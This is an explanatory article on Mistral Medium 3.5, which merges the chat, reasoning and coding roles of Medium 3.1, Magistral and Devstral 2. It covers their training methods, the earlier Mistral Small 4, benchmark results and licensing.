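# Mistral Medium 3.5: one model in place of Magistral, Devstral 2 and Medium 3.1

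## What did Mistral merge in April 2026?

Mistral Medium 3.5 is a large language model, a program that produces text, including computer code, by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The French company Mistral AI released it in public preview on 29 April 2026. Until then, Mistral had kept separate models for general conversation, step-by-step reasoning and programming. Medium 3.5 replaced all three in the company's own products. In its launch post, *Remote agents in Vibe. Powered by Mistral Medium 3.5*, the company called it "our first flagship merged model". Mistral had already tried the same design in March with a lighter, non-flagship model, Mistral Small 4.

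Mistral announced in its launch post that Medium 3.5 had become the default model in Le Chat, the company's chat assistant, and had replaced Devstral 2 in the Vibe CLI, a command-line coding tool. Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B*, the model card (a page describing the model for its users), also lists Medium 3.1 and Magistral, the company's reasoning model, as models that Medium 3.5 replaces in Le Chat. The release dates below come from Mistral AI's *Changelog*.

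| Work | Earlier model | Its latest version came out on | Where Medium 3.5 took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 12 August 2025 | Le Chat |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Magistral (version 1.2) | 17 September 2025 | Le Chat |
| Coding | Devstral 2 | 9 December 2025 | Vibe |

### Weights, tokens and kinds of model

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model's predictions improve. A checkpoint is one stored set of these numbers. Users can download Medium 3.5's checkpoint from *Mistral-Medium-3.5-128B*, Mistral AI's repository for the model on the sharing site Hugging Face. The checkpoint fills three files totaling about 134 gigabytes, or roughly one byte for each of the model's 128 billion parameters. Three more files hold the same weights in the layout that another software library expects, which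 brings the whole repository to 267 gigabytes. Small settings files control how software loads the weights, and an error in them can hurt the model's performance even when the weights are correct. Mistral AI disclosed that one of these files initially had a wrong entry, which worsened performance on long inputs, and fixed it within days.

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are usually short words or fragments of longer ones. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. It learns about language, facts and code this way, but doesn't develop a settled way of behaving towards a user. Developers teach it that in post-training, using examples of good responses and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a score is used to strengthen whatever led to success. The International AI Safety Report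 2026 observed that improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training, according to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

Post-training can also make two models from one developer differ. An instruct model learns to follow instructions and answer directly, while a reasoning model learns to write out a chain of thought before answering, working through intermediate steps and often revisiting them. The extra text takes time and costs money, which isn't worthwhile for a simple question but often is for a hard math problem.

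A coding agent is a language model inside a program that lets it open the files of a software project, edit them, run the tests, read the error messages and try again. This work requires training in using tools over many steps, as well as knowledge of programming languages. Mistral AI presented Devstral 2 as an "agentic coding model for autonomous software engineering", where "agentic" refers to this loop of acting and checking.

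The merged model has to use the same weights to answer a greeting in one line and to write pages of working for a proof. Mistral handles this with a setting on each request, `reasoning_effort`, which is "none" for a direct reply or "high" for a chain of thought.

### Size, inputs and licence

Medium 3.5 has 128 billion parameters. Its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, is 256,000 tokens, or exactly 262,144 according to NVIDIA's *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B* (2026). Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.1* (2025) lists half that limit for Medium 3.1. Medium 3.5 accepts text and images and returns text. Mistral has published the weights under a modified MIT licence.

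It is also a dense model, which means it uses all of its parameters for every token. Many large models of the past two years, including several of Mistral's, are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks and pass each token through only a few. The Decoder's *Mistral's new flagship Medium 3.5 folds chat, reasoning, and code into one* reports that Mistral Large 3 uses 41 billion of its 675 billion parameters per token, and Mistral Small 4 uses 6 billion of its 119 billion. Computation per token grows roughly with the number of parameters in use, so Medium 3.5 needs about three times as much as Large 3 and about twenty times as much as Small 4. Small 4 still takes up nearly as much memory as Medium 3.5 at the same numerical precision. The Decoder judged the dense design a conservative choice, expensive to run but simpler to deploy.

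An MIT licence usually lets anyone do almost anything with the material, but Mistral's modified version takes that freedom away from large companies. On the model card, Mistral mentions only "exceptions for companies with large revenue". Under the version attached to Devstral 2, Mistral AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), a company whose worldwide revenue exceeded $20 million in the preceding month has no rights, and must either ask Mistral for a commercial licence or use the model on Mistral's own servers. Large 3 and Small 4 carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no revenue limit.

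### One checkpoint, one default and the older lines

Coverage of the launch tended to treat three claims as one: that Medium 3.5 is a single set of weights, that it became the default model in Mistral's products, and that the older product lines ended. The claims rest on different evidence, and only two of them were true in April 2026.

Medium 3.5 is a single set of weights. This is the easiest claim to check, because Mistral published one checkpoint, which anyone with enough storage can inspect. The sample programs on the model card send ordinary instructions, requests that use a calculator and questions about images to the same model, and they switch its chain of thought on or off with `reasoning_effort`.

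Le Chat's default model is a product decision that Mistral can change at any time without changing any model's weights. A default also leaves room for alternatives. Vibe CLI users can select a model by name or edit a configuration file to use a different one, including one that runs on their own machines. *Mistral AI*, from the German news site heise, reported only that Medium 3.5 replaced Devstral 2 in the Vibe CLI and became the standard model in Le Chat. The Decoder wrote that Mistral had merged its separate models "into a single product", but in April the chat assistant and the coding tool were still two products running on the same model.

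Mistral did join the products a month later. On 28 May, it renamed Le Chat as Vibe and made the name cover both office work and coding (Mistral AI, *Vibe gets to work*, 2026). Mistral AI's *Le Chat is now Vibe* lists three modes under the new name: Work, Code, and Chat, which keeps the old turn-by-turn conversation. In the April announcements, "Vibe" means only the coding tool, which can confuse people who read them today.

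Mistral did not announce an end to the older lines in the launch post or the model card. Mistral AI's governance page *Mistral Medium 3.0* already included the new release but still listed Medium 3.0 and Medium 3.1 as "Active". According to ChangeRadar's *Mistral*, a running record of changes to the company's models, Mistral deprecated both on 22 May, which left them available until their planned removal on 31 August. For several weeks, developers could therefore still build on Medium 3.1 while Le Chat already used its successor by default.

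Mistral AI can merge three lines of models and still keep or start others. On 16 March, the day it released Small 4, it also released Leanstral, a coding agent specialised in writing proofs that a computer can check. InformatiqueNews' *Mistral Medium 3.5, Vibe et Le Chat en IA agentique* (2026) nevertheless described Small 4 as the end of Mistral's galaxy of specialised models.

Mistral AI dates the release of Medium 3.5 to 29 April on its governance page, but to 28 April in its changelog and technical documentation. NVIDIA, which hosted the model from the start, gives 29 April for both its own site and Hugging Face. A later copy of the launch post is dated 22 May, which cannot be the original date because the model had been on Hugging Face for more than three weeks by then. Mistral deprecated the older Medium models on 22 May, so someone may have revised the post that day, but this is a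 guess. Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.5* (2026) lists the model as deprecated from 31 October 2026 and directs developers to Mistral Large 4.

### What "merged" leaves open

The word "merged" can be misread, because researchers already use it for a particular technique. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) uses *model merging* to mean combining the parameters of several trained networks. *THaLLE-ThaiLLM* (2026), a technical report on language models for finance and for Thai, describes the purpose as a single model that inherits useful behaviour from each merged checkpoint.

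The simplest form of the technique is averaging. Suppose a developer makes two copies of a base model, then trains one on reasoning and the other on code. A weight that was 0.50 in the base model becomes 0.56 in the reasoning copy and 0.47 in the coding copy. An equal average sets it to 0.515, which is the base value plus half of each change. The developer repeats this for every weight, and can give one copy a larger share of the average than the other. The merged model needs no further training, although it may well benefit from some. The copies must have the same internal layout, since each weight needs a counterpart in the other model.

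Mistral has not said that it merged the weights of existing models. In its launch post, Mistral says the model "merges" instruction-following, reasoning and coding, which are abilities, whereas a description of weight merging would list checkpoints. The *mistral-medium-3-5* entry in Microsoft Azure's model catalogue uses the stronger phrase "fully merged" and names the Instruct, Reasoning (formerly Magistral) and Devstral families as the origin. But it too describes the model as unifying the families' *capabilities*. Mistral uses "merged" to describe the result, in which one set of weights now does jobs that several models used to do.

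Mistral might have reached that result by averaging specialists, training one model on a mixture of chat, reasoning and coding tasks, having a new model imitate the outputs of older ones, or some combination of these. The download contains the final numbers but no record of how Mistral arrived at them, and NVIDIA lists the size, collection and labelling of the training data as "Undisclosed". Mistral has said that it trained the vision encoder, the component that converts images into a form the language model can use, from scratch, so that component cannot be an average of the encoders in its earlier models. The company has released nothing as specific about the language model itself, which handles the chat, reasoning and coding.

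## What were Magistral, Devstral and Medium 3.1, and why were they separate?

Mistral started all three lines within five weeks in 2025. Mistral Medium 3, the general model that Medium 3.1 later updated, came out on 7 May, the first Devstral on 20 May and the first Magistral on 10 June. Both specialist lines began as general models that Mistral trained further, Medium 3 for Magistral Medium and the smaller Mistral Small 3.1 for the first Devstral.

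| Release | Line | Models | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 May 2025 | General | Medium 3 | Undisclosed |
| 20 May 2025 | Coding | Devstral Small 1.0 | 24 billion |
| 10 June 2025 | Reasoning | Magistral Small 1.0, Magistral Medium 1.0 | 24 billion, undisclosed |
| 10 July 2025 | Coding | Devstral Small 1.1, Devstral Medium 1.0 | 24 billion, undisclosed |
| 12 August 2025 | General | Medium 3.1 | Undisclosed |
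| 18 September 2025 | Reasoning | Magistral Small 1.2, Magistral Medium 1.2 | 24 billion, undisclosed |
| 9 December 2025 | Coding | Devstral 2, Devstral Small 2 | 123 billion, 24 billion |

The September date comes from Mistral AI's *Magistral Medium 1.2* (2025) and is one day later than the date in the company's changelog. Mistral offered the weights of every "Small" model for download, but not those of the "Medium" models. Devstral 2 was the first large model with downloadable weights in any of the three lines.

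Medium 3 was a general-purpose model with a context window of 128,000 tokens, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3* (2025). NVIDIA described it as a dense model that takes text and images and returns text. Its weights were closed, but customers could run it on their own machines with at least four GPUs, according to Simon Willison's *Medium is the new large* (2025). Mistral AI described the August update, Medium 3.1, as "Improving tone and performance".

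### How Mistral turned Medium 3 into Magistral

Mistral AI's launch post, *Magistral* (2025), presented Magistral as the company's first reasoning model and announced a "Think mode" for it in Le Chat. The accompanying paper, *Magistral* (Rastogi, Jiang, Lo and colleagues, 2025), describes how the team trained Magistral Medium from the instruct version of Medium 3, using reinforcement learning alone. Developers often begin by training a model to imitate solutions from an existing reasoning model, but the team skipped that step to see how far reinforcement learning could get by itself. Magistral Small was trained to imitate Magistral Medium's solutions before its own reinforcement learning.

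The method needs problems whose answers a program can check. The team used math problems that end in a number or an expression, and programming problems that come with tests. They started with about 699,000 math problems. They removed incomplete or uncheckable ones, such as proofs, which left 501,000, then removed those that were too easy or too hard, which left 38,000. They judged difficulty by running an older model, Mistral Large 2, on each problem 16 times. That model was too weak to distinguish hard problems from impossible ones, so they trained a 24-billion-parameter model on the first selection and used it to reassess the difficulty of the whole collection. They also added 35,000 programming problems. The training set contained no images or ordinary conversation.

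Their algorithm was a modified form of group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. "Policy" is the term in reinforcement learning for the model in training, seen as a rule for choosing the next token. Each round has four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, each with its own chain of thought.
2. A checking program gives each answer a reward.
3. The training software subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The result is the answer's advantage, which is positive if the answer did better than the group.
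4. The software adjusts the weights to make the tokens of better-than-average answers more likely and those of worse-than-average answers less likely.

An older algorithm, PPO, uses a second model, called a critic, to estimate how well an answer should score. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, so there is no critic to train.

Rastogi and colleagues set the rewards by rules. An answer that broke the required format, for example by leaving out the separate thinking section, got 0 and no further grading. An answer in the correct format got 0.1, plus another 0.9 if the final result was right or the code passed all its tests. They added 0.1 if the problem, the thoughts and the answer were all in one language, because early versions had mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. They subtracted up to 0.1 when an answer came close to the length limit.

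Suppose the model writes four answers to a math problem. Leaving aside the language bonus and the length penalty, the rewards might look like this:

| Answer | Format | Final result | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct | Right | 1.0 | +0.7 |
| B | Correct | Wrong | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| C | Correct | Wrong | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| D | Broken | Not graded | 0.0 | −0.3 |

The average reward is 0.3, so A's advantage is 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7. The update makes A's tokens more likely and the other three answers' tokens less likely, with the strongest push against D's. If all four answers had been right, every advantage would have been zero and the group would have contributed nothing to the update, so the team discarded such groups.

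Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is about 0.41 here. Other researchers had warned that this gives extra weight to very easy and very hard problems, because their rewards vary little. Rastogi and colleagues instead rescaled across a larger batch of answers, but this made no significant difference in their comparison.

The full objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, is:

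$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{G}|o_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}\big(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}\big)\hat{A}_i\Big)\right]$$

Here $G$ is the number of answers in the group, $|o_i|$ is the length of answer $i$ in tokens, and $\hat{A}_i$ is its rescaled advantage. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability that the updated model assigns to token $t$ of that answer, divided by the token's probability when the model generated the answer. The two sums add up one term per token, and the fraction in front divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so each token has equal weight whether its answer is long or short. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many problems.

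The "clip" part limits how much a single update can change a token's probability. If a token in answer A had a probability of 0.10 and $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ is 0.28, the objective stops growing once that probability reaches 0.128, which removes the incentive to raise it further in that round. The team kept $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ between 0.26 and 0.28. A lower value would have further restricted increases in the probability of unlikely tokens, some of which begin a useful line of reasoning.

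Mistral also dropped standard GRPO's KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from its starting point. The team found that the model moved far away even with the penalty, and that the comparison wasn't worth keeping a second copy of the model in memory. Nothing in the training objective therefore kept Magistral Medium's behaviour close to Medium 3's.

As training went on, the team moved to harder problems and raised the length the model could write without penalty from 16,000 tokens to 24,000 and then 32,000. In a related run with a 24-billion-parameter model, the reward grew roughly with the logarithm of the answer's length. Each doubling in length therefore added about the same reward, so equal gains required more and more extra tokens.

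### What Magistral gained and what it kept

The gains were largest in competition math and programming. The scores below are percentages from Rastogi and colleagues. AIME is an American high school math competition, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Benchmark | Medium 3 | Magistral Medium |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.8 | 73.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 21.2 | 64.9 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.0 | 94.3 |
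| GPQA (science) | 59.6 | 70.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 29.1 | 59.4 |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 28.9 | 47.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only | 4.4 | 9.0 |

The AIME scores are averages over 64 runs. The 2024 score almost tripled, rising by nearly 50 percentage points, which the paper describes as a gain of nearly 50%. When the team took the most common of 64 answers to each question, Magistral Medium reached 90%.

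According to Mistral AI's *Magistral Small 1.2*, Magistral Medium 1.1 scored slightly lower than version 1.0 on both AIME tests, but version 1.2 rose to 91.8% on the 2024 test and 83.5% on the 2025 test.

The results on other abilities are more relevant to whether Mistral needed separate models. Medium 3 could already handle images, and Rastogi and colleagues found that its scores on several image tests rose after new training on only math and code, with no images. One would expect such training to weaken a model's other skills, especially without a penalty for drifting from the original model. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions with pictures, the score rose by 5 points to 70%. On MMMU-Pro, a harder successor, it rose by 4.4 points to 57.9% on the standard version and by 12 points to 52.1% on a version that tests vision more heavily. The gains were largest on science questions that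 require reasoning in text. The paper reports no decline on "most" image benchmarks, so scores may have fallen on others.

The score for function calling, in which a model requests an outside tool such as a search engine, went from 87.2 to 87.4 on Mistral's internal test. The score for following instructions went from 86.8 to 87.4 on the company's corrected version of IFEval, a public test. Both differences are small enough to treat as no change.

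Reasoning skills also carried over between math and code. Training a 24-billion-parameter model on math alone raised its LiveCodeBench score from 22.7% to 38.3%, and training it on code alone raised its AIME 2024 score from 32.2% to 49.7%.

This is good evidence that a model can learn to reason at length without losing its other skills. It weakens the idea that Mistral had to keep reasoning in a separate model to protect its general one. But the team did not report how well Magistral Medium answered without a chain of thought or whether people liked talking to it, and a chat model has to do well on both. The paper's programming tests are also mostly self-contained exercises, unlike the work Mistral designed Devstral for.

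### Devstral and work on whole codebases

Mistral developed the first Devstral with All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands, an open platform for coding agents. In All Hands AI's launch post, *Devstral*, Wang and Neubig (2025) saw a need for the model because language models were already excellent at writing single functions but struggled with real software projects. In those projects, a programmer must understand a large codebase, see how distant parts depend on each other and find subtle bugs.

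OpenHands is a scaffold, the program that a coding agent's model runs inside. Given a report that an online shop charges the wrong tax, the agent might search the project for the tax calculation, open two files, discover that one rounds too early, edit both and run the tests. The model must decide what to do at each step, and an early mistake can spoil everything that follows.

In the technical report *Devstral*, Rozière, Neubig, Guinet and colleagues (2025) describe training on records of such work. They ran an agent in SWE-Gym, a collection of software tasks for training, and used each project's tests to judge the resulting code. They first trained the model on a large set of attempts that passed a rough filter, then on a smaller set that passed the strictest one. The resulting model then made further attempts, and they improved it with reinforcement learning. They mixed in some ordinary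 text to preserve its general grasp of language.

Unlike Magistral, Devstral lost its ability to process images and became text-only. Mistral AI's *Devstral Small 1.0* states that the company removed the vision encoder before training.

Devstral Small 1.0 scored 46.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from the code-hosting site GitHub that people have screened for correctness. Rozière and colleagues allowed up to three attempts at each problem, and the model scored 43.0% in the first round. The score fell to 36.8% when they lowered the limit from 50 steps per attempt to 30, but raising it from 50 to 100 did not improve the score.

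Under the same protocol, Devstral beat Qwen 3 235B and DeepSeek-V3, which are about 10 and 28 times its size. This shows that training on agent tasks can make up for a great deal of size. The report also treats the result as evidence for specialised models, but the larger models had not received the same training, so it can't show that the trained model has to be a specialist. Devstral also had an advantage because it had trained in OpenHands, the scaffold used for the test.

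To address this dependence, the team trained the next version, Devstral Small 1.1, on a variety of simulated scaffolds and two tool-calling formats. Mistral AI's *Devstral Small 1.1* reports that the model scored 53.6% and works better in other coding environments. The larger Devstral Medium, released at the same time, scored 61.6%, according to The Decoder's *Mistral says its latest coding model beats Gemini 2.5 Pro*.

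Devstral 2 followed in December. Its release post, Mistral AI's *Introducing* (2025), describes a dense model with 123 billion parameters and a context window of 256,000 tokens, and reports a score of 72.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Devstral Small 2 has about a fifth as many parameters (24 billion) and scored 68.0%, only about four points lower. Mistral designed Devstral 2 to explore a codebase, coordinate changes across several files, track the libraries a project depends on, and retry after a failure. The post does not explain how Mistral trained the model.

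Mistral also paid an outside firm to have people compare Devstral 2 with two competitors in Cline, another coding agent. Devstral 2 won 42.8% of its comparisons with DeepSeek V3.2 and lost 28.6%. Mistral acknowledged in the post that the evaluators still clearly preferred Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Reasons for keeping the models apart

Mistral never published a full argument for having three lines. It gave some reasons in papers and launch posts, and others can be inferred from how it built and released the models.

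One reason Mistral gave for offering separate models is that reasoning makes outputs longer. If a direct answer takes 300 tokens and a reasoning model writes 6,000 tokens of thought before it, the provider generates 21 times as much text and, at the same speed, the user waits 21 times as long for the complete answer. In *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025), Mistral AI argued that the number of tokens a model writes matters as much as its size. It therefore released its small Ministral 3 models in separate instruct and reasoning versions, and recommended the reasoning versions for cases where only accuracy matters.

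Mistral also found that reasoning can make a model worse to chat with. In *Ministral 3*, Liu, Khandelwal, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) added long chains of thought to the training examples for an instruct model. The more they added, the better the model did in math and science, but it also began to second-guess itself and ramble in its replies, which they judged "undesirable and unnatural for a general-purpose chat model". In one sample, it repeatedly interrupts its solution to a short problem about number bases with "Wait".

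Conversely, the Ministral reasoning models were worse at conversation. To address this, Liu and colleagues trained them further, using a second model that compared pairs of answers, with the thinking removed, and predicted which one people would prefer. Chat scores rose substantially for the models with 14 and 8 billion parameters, but the one with 3 billion showed no significant gain on public tests. The conflict between reasoning and conversation could therefore be at least partly resolved. These experiments used small models, and Mistral published them in January 2026, so they may not explain its decisions of mid-2025.

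The stated reason for making Devstral a separate model was efficiency. Rozière and colleagues attributed its strong results at only 24 billion parameters to its focus on software engineering. A model that size can run on a single consumer graphics card or a Mac with 32 gigabytes of memory. This argument fits the small Devstral models better than Devstral 2, which needs at least four data-center GPUs.

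One plausible reason for keeping the models separate is that they used different settings, though this is an inference. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and a low value makes a model more predictable. Mistral recommended 0.7 for Magistral and 0.2 for Devstral 2, and used 0.15 in its examples for the earlier Devstral models. Magistral also came with its own system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's message, which told it to draft its thoughts first. Rastogi and colleagues had found their training quite sensitive to the wording of this prompt. Separate models let Mistral give each one suitable defaults. This was convenient but didn't require separate weights, because software can change the temperature and system prompt with every request.

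Another inferred reason, probably a stronger one, is that Mistral could update separate models on independent schedules. It released Devstral Small 1.1 seven weeks after the first version, with improvements mainly to the training data, and did not need to check whether the change had made Le Chat less pleasant to talk to. Mistral said in the Magistral launch post that it wanted to improve that model quickly. It did not give this as its reason for keeping Magistral separate, but a team can move faster when its changes affect only one product.

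By the end of 2025, the models had begun to overlap. Mistral had recommended Magistral for creative writing and other general uses from the start, and with version 1.2 it added image input and promised a better tone and shorter answers to easy questions. Willison (2025) noted that Mistral had called this release a minor update, but he considered the image input a notable improvement. Devstral Small 2 also accepted images. Yet when Mistral released Large 3 as an instruct model on 2 December 2025, it promised a separate reasoning version.

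## What did Mistral Small 4 try first, in March 2026?

Mistral released Mistral Small 4 on 16 March 2026, three and a half months after promising a separate reasoning version of Large 3. The new model could either answer directly or reason at length with the same weights. *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (Mistral AI, 2026) presented it as the company's first model to combine Magistral's reasoning, Devstral's agentic coding and the image understanding of the earlier Pixtral models.

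Image understanding was the least new of these, since all three lines already included models that accepted images. Mistral AI's model card, *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B*, lists the instruct, Magistral and Devstral families but not Pixtral.

Two weeks after Small 4's release, Mistral's chief scientist, Guillaume Lample, described on the *Latent Space* podcast how the company develops its models. Each team builds a model for one capability, and Mistral merges that capability into its main model once the work is mature enough. Small 4 was the first model to combine them all. On this account, Magistral and Devstral were partly stages of development, which is another reason to keep them separate for a while. Lample did not explain how the merging works technically.

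### A "small" model with 119 billion parameters

Small 4 has a mixture-of-experts design with 128 sub-networks, called experts. For each token, a selector inside the model chooses four experts to process it. Developers normally let training determine what each expert learns, so the term "expert" doesn't imply that one handles math and another handles code, or that Magistral and Devstral remain inside as separate parts.

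Each token uses 4 of the 128 experts, or about 3%, but 6 billion of the 119 billion parameters, or about 5%. The second share is larger because it also includes parts of the model that every token uses. Mistral's announcement gives 6 billion active parameters, or 8 billion with the layers that convert tokens into numbers and back, while the model card gives 6.5 billion.

The previous Small model, 3.2, had 24 billion parameters. InformatiqueNews' *Mistral Small 4 unifie raisonnement, vision et code ouvert* pointed out that the earlier Small models could run on a laptop, while Small 4 needs data-center hardware. When the podcast's hosts asked what "small" now meant, Lample said it referred to active parameters and conceded that Mistral could have called the model Medium. Small 4 has a context window of 256,000 tokens, twice that of Small 3.2, and an Apache 2.0 licence.

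### What Mistral claimed for each mode

Mistral introduced the `reasoning_effort` setting with Mistral Small 4. It claimed that "none" gives the same chat style as Small 3.2, and that "high" gives answers as wordy as those of earlier Magistral models. NVIDIA's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B* (2026) gives Magistral Small 1.2 as an example of those earlier models. Both claims are about the style and length of the answers, not their accuracy.

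Mistral recommended a temperature of 0.7 for "high", as it had for Magistral, and 0 to 0.7 for "none". A developer who switches modes may therefore have to change the temperature too.

Mistral also compared the quality of Small 4's answers with that of its earlier models. The Decoder's *Mistral's new Small 4 model punches above its weight* reports that with reasoning on, Small 4 did about as well as Magistral Medium 1.2 and Magistral Small 1.2, or better, on four tests: AA-LCR (questions about long documents), AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench and Collie (writing under constraints). VentureBeat reported that Small 4 scored close to Medium 3.1 and Large 3 on Mistral's benchmarks, particularly on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects.

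The evidence on coding was weaker. LiveCodeBench consists of self-contained exercises, and Mistral quoted no score in the text of its announcement for SWE-bench Verified, the test of real software problems it had used to present Devstral. The published comparisons are therefore much stronger evidence that Small 4 can replace Magistral than that it can replace Devstral.

Mistral also compared the model's scores with the length of its output. On AA-LCR, Small 4 scored 0.72 with an average output of 1,600 characters (roughly 270 words). Models from the Chinese Qwen family produced 5,800 to 6,100 characters for comparable scores. On LiveCodeBench, Small 4 beat OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B with 20% less output.

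VentureBeat reported that Small 4 wrote 2,100 characters without reasoning and 18,700 with it, about nine times as many. GPT-OSS 120B wrote 23,600. Because GPT-OSS 120B is a reasoning model, the fairer comparison is with Small 4's reasoning mode, which wrote about a fifth less, in line with Mistral's claim.

### What outside testing found

Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, published its results in a statement that the cryptocurrency exchange OKX reposted. Its Intelligence Index combines several tests into one score. On the version it used in March, the results were:

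| Model | Index score |
|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 15 |
| Mistral Small 4, "none" | 19 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 23 |
| Magistral Medium 1.2 | 27 |
| Mistral Small 4, "high" | 27 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 33 |
| NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Super | 36 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 42 |

Small 4's tie with Magistral Medium 1.2 is the best outside evidence that the merged model could take over Magistral's work. The last three models in the table have about as many total parameters as Small 4 and scored clearly higher, but they generated between 78 and 110 million tokens over the whole index, compared with Small 4's 52 million. Mistral was right that Small 4 was concise, but its lead over GPT-OSS 120B did not extend to this wider set of tests.

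Small 4 used about 4 million tokens without reasoning. With reasoning, it wrote thirteen times as much text and scored eight points higher. At Mistral's price of $0.60 per million output tokens, this raised the cost of the output from $2.40 to about $31. Users wait 14.5 seconds for the answer to begin with reasoning on and 1.6 seconds with it off, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral Small 4*. The same page now shows an index score of 4, which is not comparable with the March score of 27 because Artificial Analysis has since rebuilt the index from different tests.

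Dataconomy's *Mistral Small 4 (Reasoning)* (2026), *Mistral Small 4 (Non-reasoning)* and *Mistral Small 3.2* (2026) give more detailed results from Artificial Analysis, with scores as percentages.

| Test | Small 3.2 | Small 4, "none" | Small 4, "high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 17.3 | 21.3 | 44.7 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard (command-line tasks) | 6.8 | 10.6 | 17.4 |
| τ²-bench (customer service with tools) | 29.5 | 18.4 | 41.2 |

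The AA-LCR row is hard to reconcile with Mistral's announcement. Artificial Analysis, which created the test, measured 44.7%, while Mistral reported 0.72 (72%). The two companies may have used different prompts or grading, but a 27-point gap is too large to dismiss as noise. Mistral's comparison with the Qwen models depends on the higher figure, because it claims equal scores from much shorter outputs.

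On τ²-bench, Small 4 in direct mode scored 11 points lower than Small 3.2, the model whose chat style it was supposed to match. With reasoning on, it scored 12 points higher. A company that had built a customer-service agent on Small 3.2 might therefore have had to turn reasoning on, and pay for the longer outputs, to avoid a decline. Merging may not have caused the lower direct-mode score, because Mistral had also changed the model's size and architecture.

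Small 4 did better than Small 3.2 at other agentic work. Artificial Analysis gave it an Elo rating of 871 on GDPval-AA, in which models produce documents, spreadsheets and other professional work. Small 3.2 had 339 and Large 3 had 880. Under the usual Elo formula, a 532-point lead means that judges would prefer Small 4's work to Small 3.2's about 95% of the time.

### Why the speed gains are not evidence for merging

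Mistral reported that, compared with Mistral Small 3, Small 4 took 40% less time to complete a response in a setup tuned for quick replies and handled three times as many requests per second in a setup tuned for serving many users at once.

Small 3 was a dense model with 24 billion parameters. Small 4 uses about 6.5 billion per token, so it does roughly a quarter of the computation. This should make it faster even if Mistral hadn't trained it in reasoning or agentic coding. Mistral and NVIDIA also worked together to optimise the software that runs it.

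In its announcement, Mistral doesn't compare Small 4 with separate instruct, reasoning and coding models of the same architecture on the same hardware. That comparison would test the effect of merging itself.

### How people received it

VentureBeat noted that Small 4 trailed Qwen 3.5 122B and Qwen3-next 80B on LiveCodeBench, as well as Anthropic's Claude Haiku in instruct mode. These scores came from Mistral's own chart. Rob May, who runs a marketplace for small language models, told VentureBeat that Small 4 could compete technically but first had to overcome "market confusion". May thought that with so many small models already available, another risked fragmenting the market further, even if it combined several of Mistral's own.

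On release day, Willison (2026) wrote in *Introducing Mistral Small 4* that he couldn't find how to change the reasoning setting in Mistral's API documentation. He added a link to new documentation on 23 March. The announcement had named the parameter and its two values, but for up to a week, developers who relied on the documentation had no instructions for the feature that distinguished Small 4 from an ordinary instruct model.

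Willison also asked the model to write code for an image of a pelican riding a bicycle. The bicycle came out mangled and upside down. He had not found the reasoning setting, so the image is weak evidence of what the model could do with reasoning set to "high".

### From Small 4 to Medium 3.5

| | Small 4 | Medium 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Mixture-of-experts | Dense |
| Total parameters | 119 billion | 128 billion |
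| Active parameters per token | About 6 billion | 128 billion |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Modified MIT, with exceptions for large companies |
| API price per million tokens | $0.15 input, $0.60 output | $1.50 input, $7.50 output |
| Models replaced | Small 3.2, as the next release in its line | Medium 3.1 and Magistral in Le Chat, Devstral 2 in Vibe |

Mistral offered Small 4 as an alternative to Magistral and Devstral, but did not announce that it would replace them in Le Chat or Vibe. Medium 3.5 did replace them, which made it the larger commitment, at ten times Small 4's input price and more than twelve times its output price. Mistral deprecated Medium 3.5 in October, but Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4* (2026) still lists Small 4 as generally available.

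Medium 3.5 has the same two `reasoning_effort` values, recommended temperatures and context window as Small 4, and it also accepts images. On the Medium 3.5 model card, Mistral added advice to use "high" for agentic coding.

Mistral described Small 4 and Medium 3.5 in nearly the same words. Yet in Azure's catalogue, it calls Medium 3.5 its first "fully merged" model, which is hard to reconcile with what it had said about Small 4.

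Small 4 is a mixture-of-experts model and Medium 3.5 is dense, so their weights are laid out differently, and Mistral cannot have made Medium 3.5 by averaging Small 4's weights with those of a dense model. Mistral did reuse the idea of one model with a reasoning setting. It may also have reused some training data and methods, but it has not disclosed them.

Mistral has not said that Small 4 was a trial whose success persuaded it to merge its flagship too, and its launch post for Medium 3.5 does not give Small 4's results as a reason. Lample's remarks, a month before that launch, suggest that merging mature capabilities was already the company's general practice. Medium 3.5 is also large enough that Mistral probably began training it more than six weeks before its release, so public reaction to Small 4 is unlikely to have prompted the decision. Internal results from Small 4, which Mistral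 would have had earlier, could still have influenced it.

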